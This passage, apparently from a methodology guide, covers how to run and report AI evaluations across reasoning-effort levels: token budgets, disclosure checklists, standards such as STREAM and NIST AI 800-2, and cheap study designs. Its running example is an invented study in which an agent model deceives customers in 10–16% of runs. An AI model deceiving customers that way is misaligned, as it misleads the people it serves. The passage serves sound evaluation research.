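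Researchers can also use prompt instructions to vary deliberation, including on closed models. Asking for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of deliberation produces visible text they can count and read. But the request itself can change the answer before the model has deliberated, and models often don't follow length instructions. A useful control is to ask for the same number of sentences on something irrelevant, such as a description of the office in the scenario. Researchers also can't turn off hidden reasoning in many of the newest models, so the requested sentences add to an unknown amount of it, and the study has to report those hidden tokens too. On some Claude models, an instruction to write out reasoning may trigger a refusal.

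Fixing the total token budget across attempts keeps one condition from getting more resources than another. If each scenario gets 3,000 reasoning tokens, the model can make about three attempts at low effort or one at high effort. For a capability test with an automatic checker, this shows how best to use the tokens, much as an equal-cost comparison does between models. The method can be used directly on closed models, so there is no question of whether the results transfer to them.

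In a study of behaviour, however, the number of attempts is part of the treatment. With deception rates of 10% at low effort and 16% at high, three independent attempts at low effort include at least one deception 27.1% of the time, compared with 16% for a single attempt at high effort. Low effort therefore looks safer when deception is counted per reply, but more dangerous when it is counted per scenario. The relevant figure depends on whether all three replies reach a customer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the effort label changes other things too.

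### What to report

A reader who wants to interpret or repeat a comparison of settings needs the following:

- the model name in the request, the model name in the response, and the dates of the runs
- the host and any gateway, framework or harness, with versions
- every setting the researchers sent, and the documented default of any they left out
- the output cap and any limit on time, cost or turns
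- the number of items, the runs per item and the order of the calls
- reasoning tokens in each condition (mean, median and share of runs with none), visible tokens and tool calls
- the number of cut-off runs, refusals and answers from a substitute model, and how each counted in the score
- the effect with its uncertainty, which most of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed left out
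- the levels tried but not used for the main result
- the grader's model and effort level, if a model did the grading

Most of this fits in one paragraph. The invented group could write:

> We tested Model M (version 2026-10-14) through its vendor's API from November 3 to 5, 2026, without a gateway or fallback model. We ran each of 500 agent scenarios once at low effort and twice at high, with all runs in one random order and a cap of 64,000 output tokens per call. We sent all settings explicitly and publish them with the raw responses. The model used a mean of 1,000 reasoning tokens per run at low effort, and 3,000 and 3,080 in the two high-effort conditions. Mean tool calls per run also rose, from 4.0 to 6.0 and 5.9. The output cap stopped 0.2% of runs at low effort and about 2% at high. We count these runs as honest, and also report the deception rate with all of them counted as deceptive.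 A second model, run at high effort and not shown the condition, graded every run, and two of us checked 100 of its grades. We fixed this plan before the main run. A pilot on 50 other scenarios covered all five effort levels.

The group's first draft of its conclusion might read: "Reasoning makes Model M deceptive. The more it thinks, the more it lies." A version that matches the evidence is longer and less exciting:

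> In these scenarios, Model M deceived the customer in 10% of runs at low effort and 16% at high effort, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval: 2 to 10). It reasoned about three times as much at high effort but also made two more tool calls per run, so we can't say how much of the increase is due to the extra reasoning.

The rewritten version names the model and the effort levels, drops the claim of a general trend, which two levels can't establish, and gives the rival explanation next to the result. If deception also rose when the group changed the effort only for the final reply, the group could add that the increase doesn't depend on what the agent had read. Before naming reasoning as the cause, the group would want a similar result from a method that doesn't use effort levels.

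### What existing guidance asks for

Several documents already set out what evaluators should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For full credit on eliciting a model's abilities, a report must give resource limits, such as maximum tokens, and sampling parameters, such as temperature. Other criteria cover the exact model version, number of runs, uncertainty, and either results under alternative conditions or a statement that the developer didn't test any.

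These criteria would catch many of the omissions that make effort comparisons hard to interpret. But the elicitation criterion doesn't mention effort levels, and an effort level isn't a ceiling. The standard covers the token limit but not how many responses reached it. One of its example answers describes a limit of 16,384 tokens per response as generous. At max effort on a current model, that limit could cut off many runs, and the report would still earn full credit.

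Another of the standard's examples shows that a table of conditions can easily mislead. An invented model scores 52.6% with a standard token limit and 63.7% with an extended one, but the first score is the average of five runs and the second is the best of five. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the 11.1-point gain comes from the longer limit. The table discloses both changes, though a reader still has to notice them, and McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation.

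The US government's guidance covers more kinds of test. NIST announced its draft AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft offers voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to recognize behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation.

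NAAIMES builds on the NIST draft and covers effort more directly than STREAM does. It tells evaluators to report the effort level alongside the results, record the host, and log every setting. It also recognizes that identical settings aren't always fair, because a setting that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators should always score every model the same way, but how far they standardize prompts and inference settings depends on their goal.

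The guidance does not ask for a manipulation check, so an evaluator can follow it by reporting "high" without showing that the model reasoned more at that setting. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deception studies, and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents.

According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For effort levels, random call order supports internal validity, testing the levels that people use supports external validity, and complete settings and logs support reproducibility. In the usual sense of these terms, a study could meet all three requirements and still be wrong about reasoning. The invented group's 6-point difference is internally valid,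 may hold for real customers, and should reappear if someone repeats the study. Whether to call it an effect of reasoning is a question of construct validity, which none of the three requirements covers.

### When a full sweep costs too much

Running 500 scenarios at five effort levels takes 2,500 runs, which even a small team can often afford if each run is a single question. All the data collection for *The Price of Thinking*, including its pilots and 360 main calls, cost about $33. Agent runs can cost more. At the average costs Sun and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro tasks it always solved, 500 tasks would cost about $135 at low effort and $620 at xhigh, before any repeats.

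A minimum design tests two levels, the second on only a subset of items, and keeps full logs. The team runs all 500 scenarios at the level its claim requires and a random 100 at one other level, which adds 20% to the number of runs. The second level should be the one most likely to change the conclusion, such as the highest level in a study of the product's default.

A hundred scenarios are plenty to show that reasoning tripled or tool calls rose by half, but too few to settle small differences in behaviour. With true rates of 10% and 16%, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, so the 6-point gap would be inconclusive. A change as large as the 20-point rise in safe responses that Fu and colleagues found in gpt-oss-120b would be hard to miss. The team can therefore learn whether its result depends heavily on the effort level, and can report its other findings for one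 level only.

NAAIMES leaves open which practices a team with little money should put first. Full logs are the strongest candidate, because they cost almost nothing and nobody can recreate them later. The team should save each raw response before extracting the answer, so that it can rescore any good answer that a faulty parser marks as a failure. It can test another effort level later if the vendor still offers the model, but if it kept only the scores, it can't find out how much the model reasoned in the original runs.
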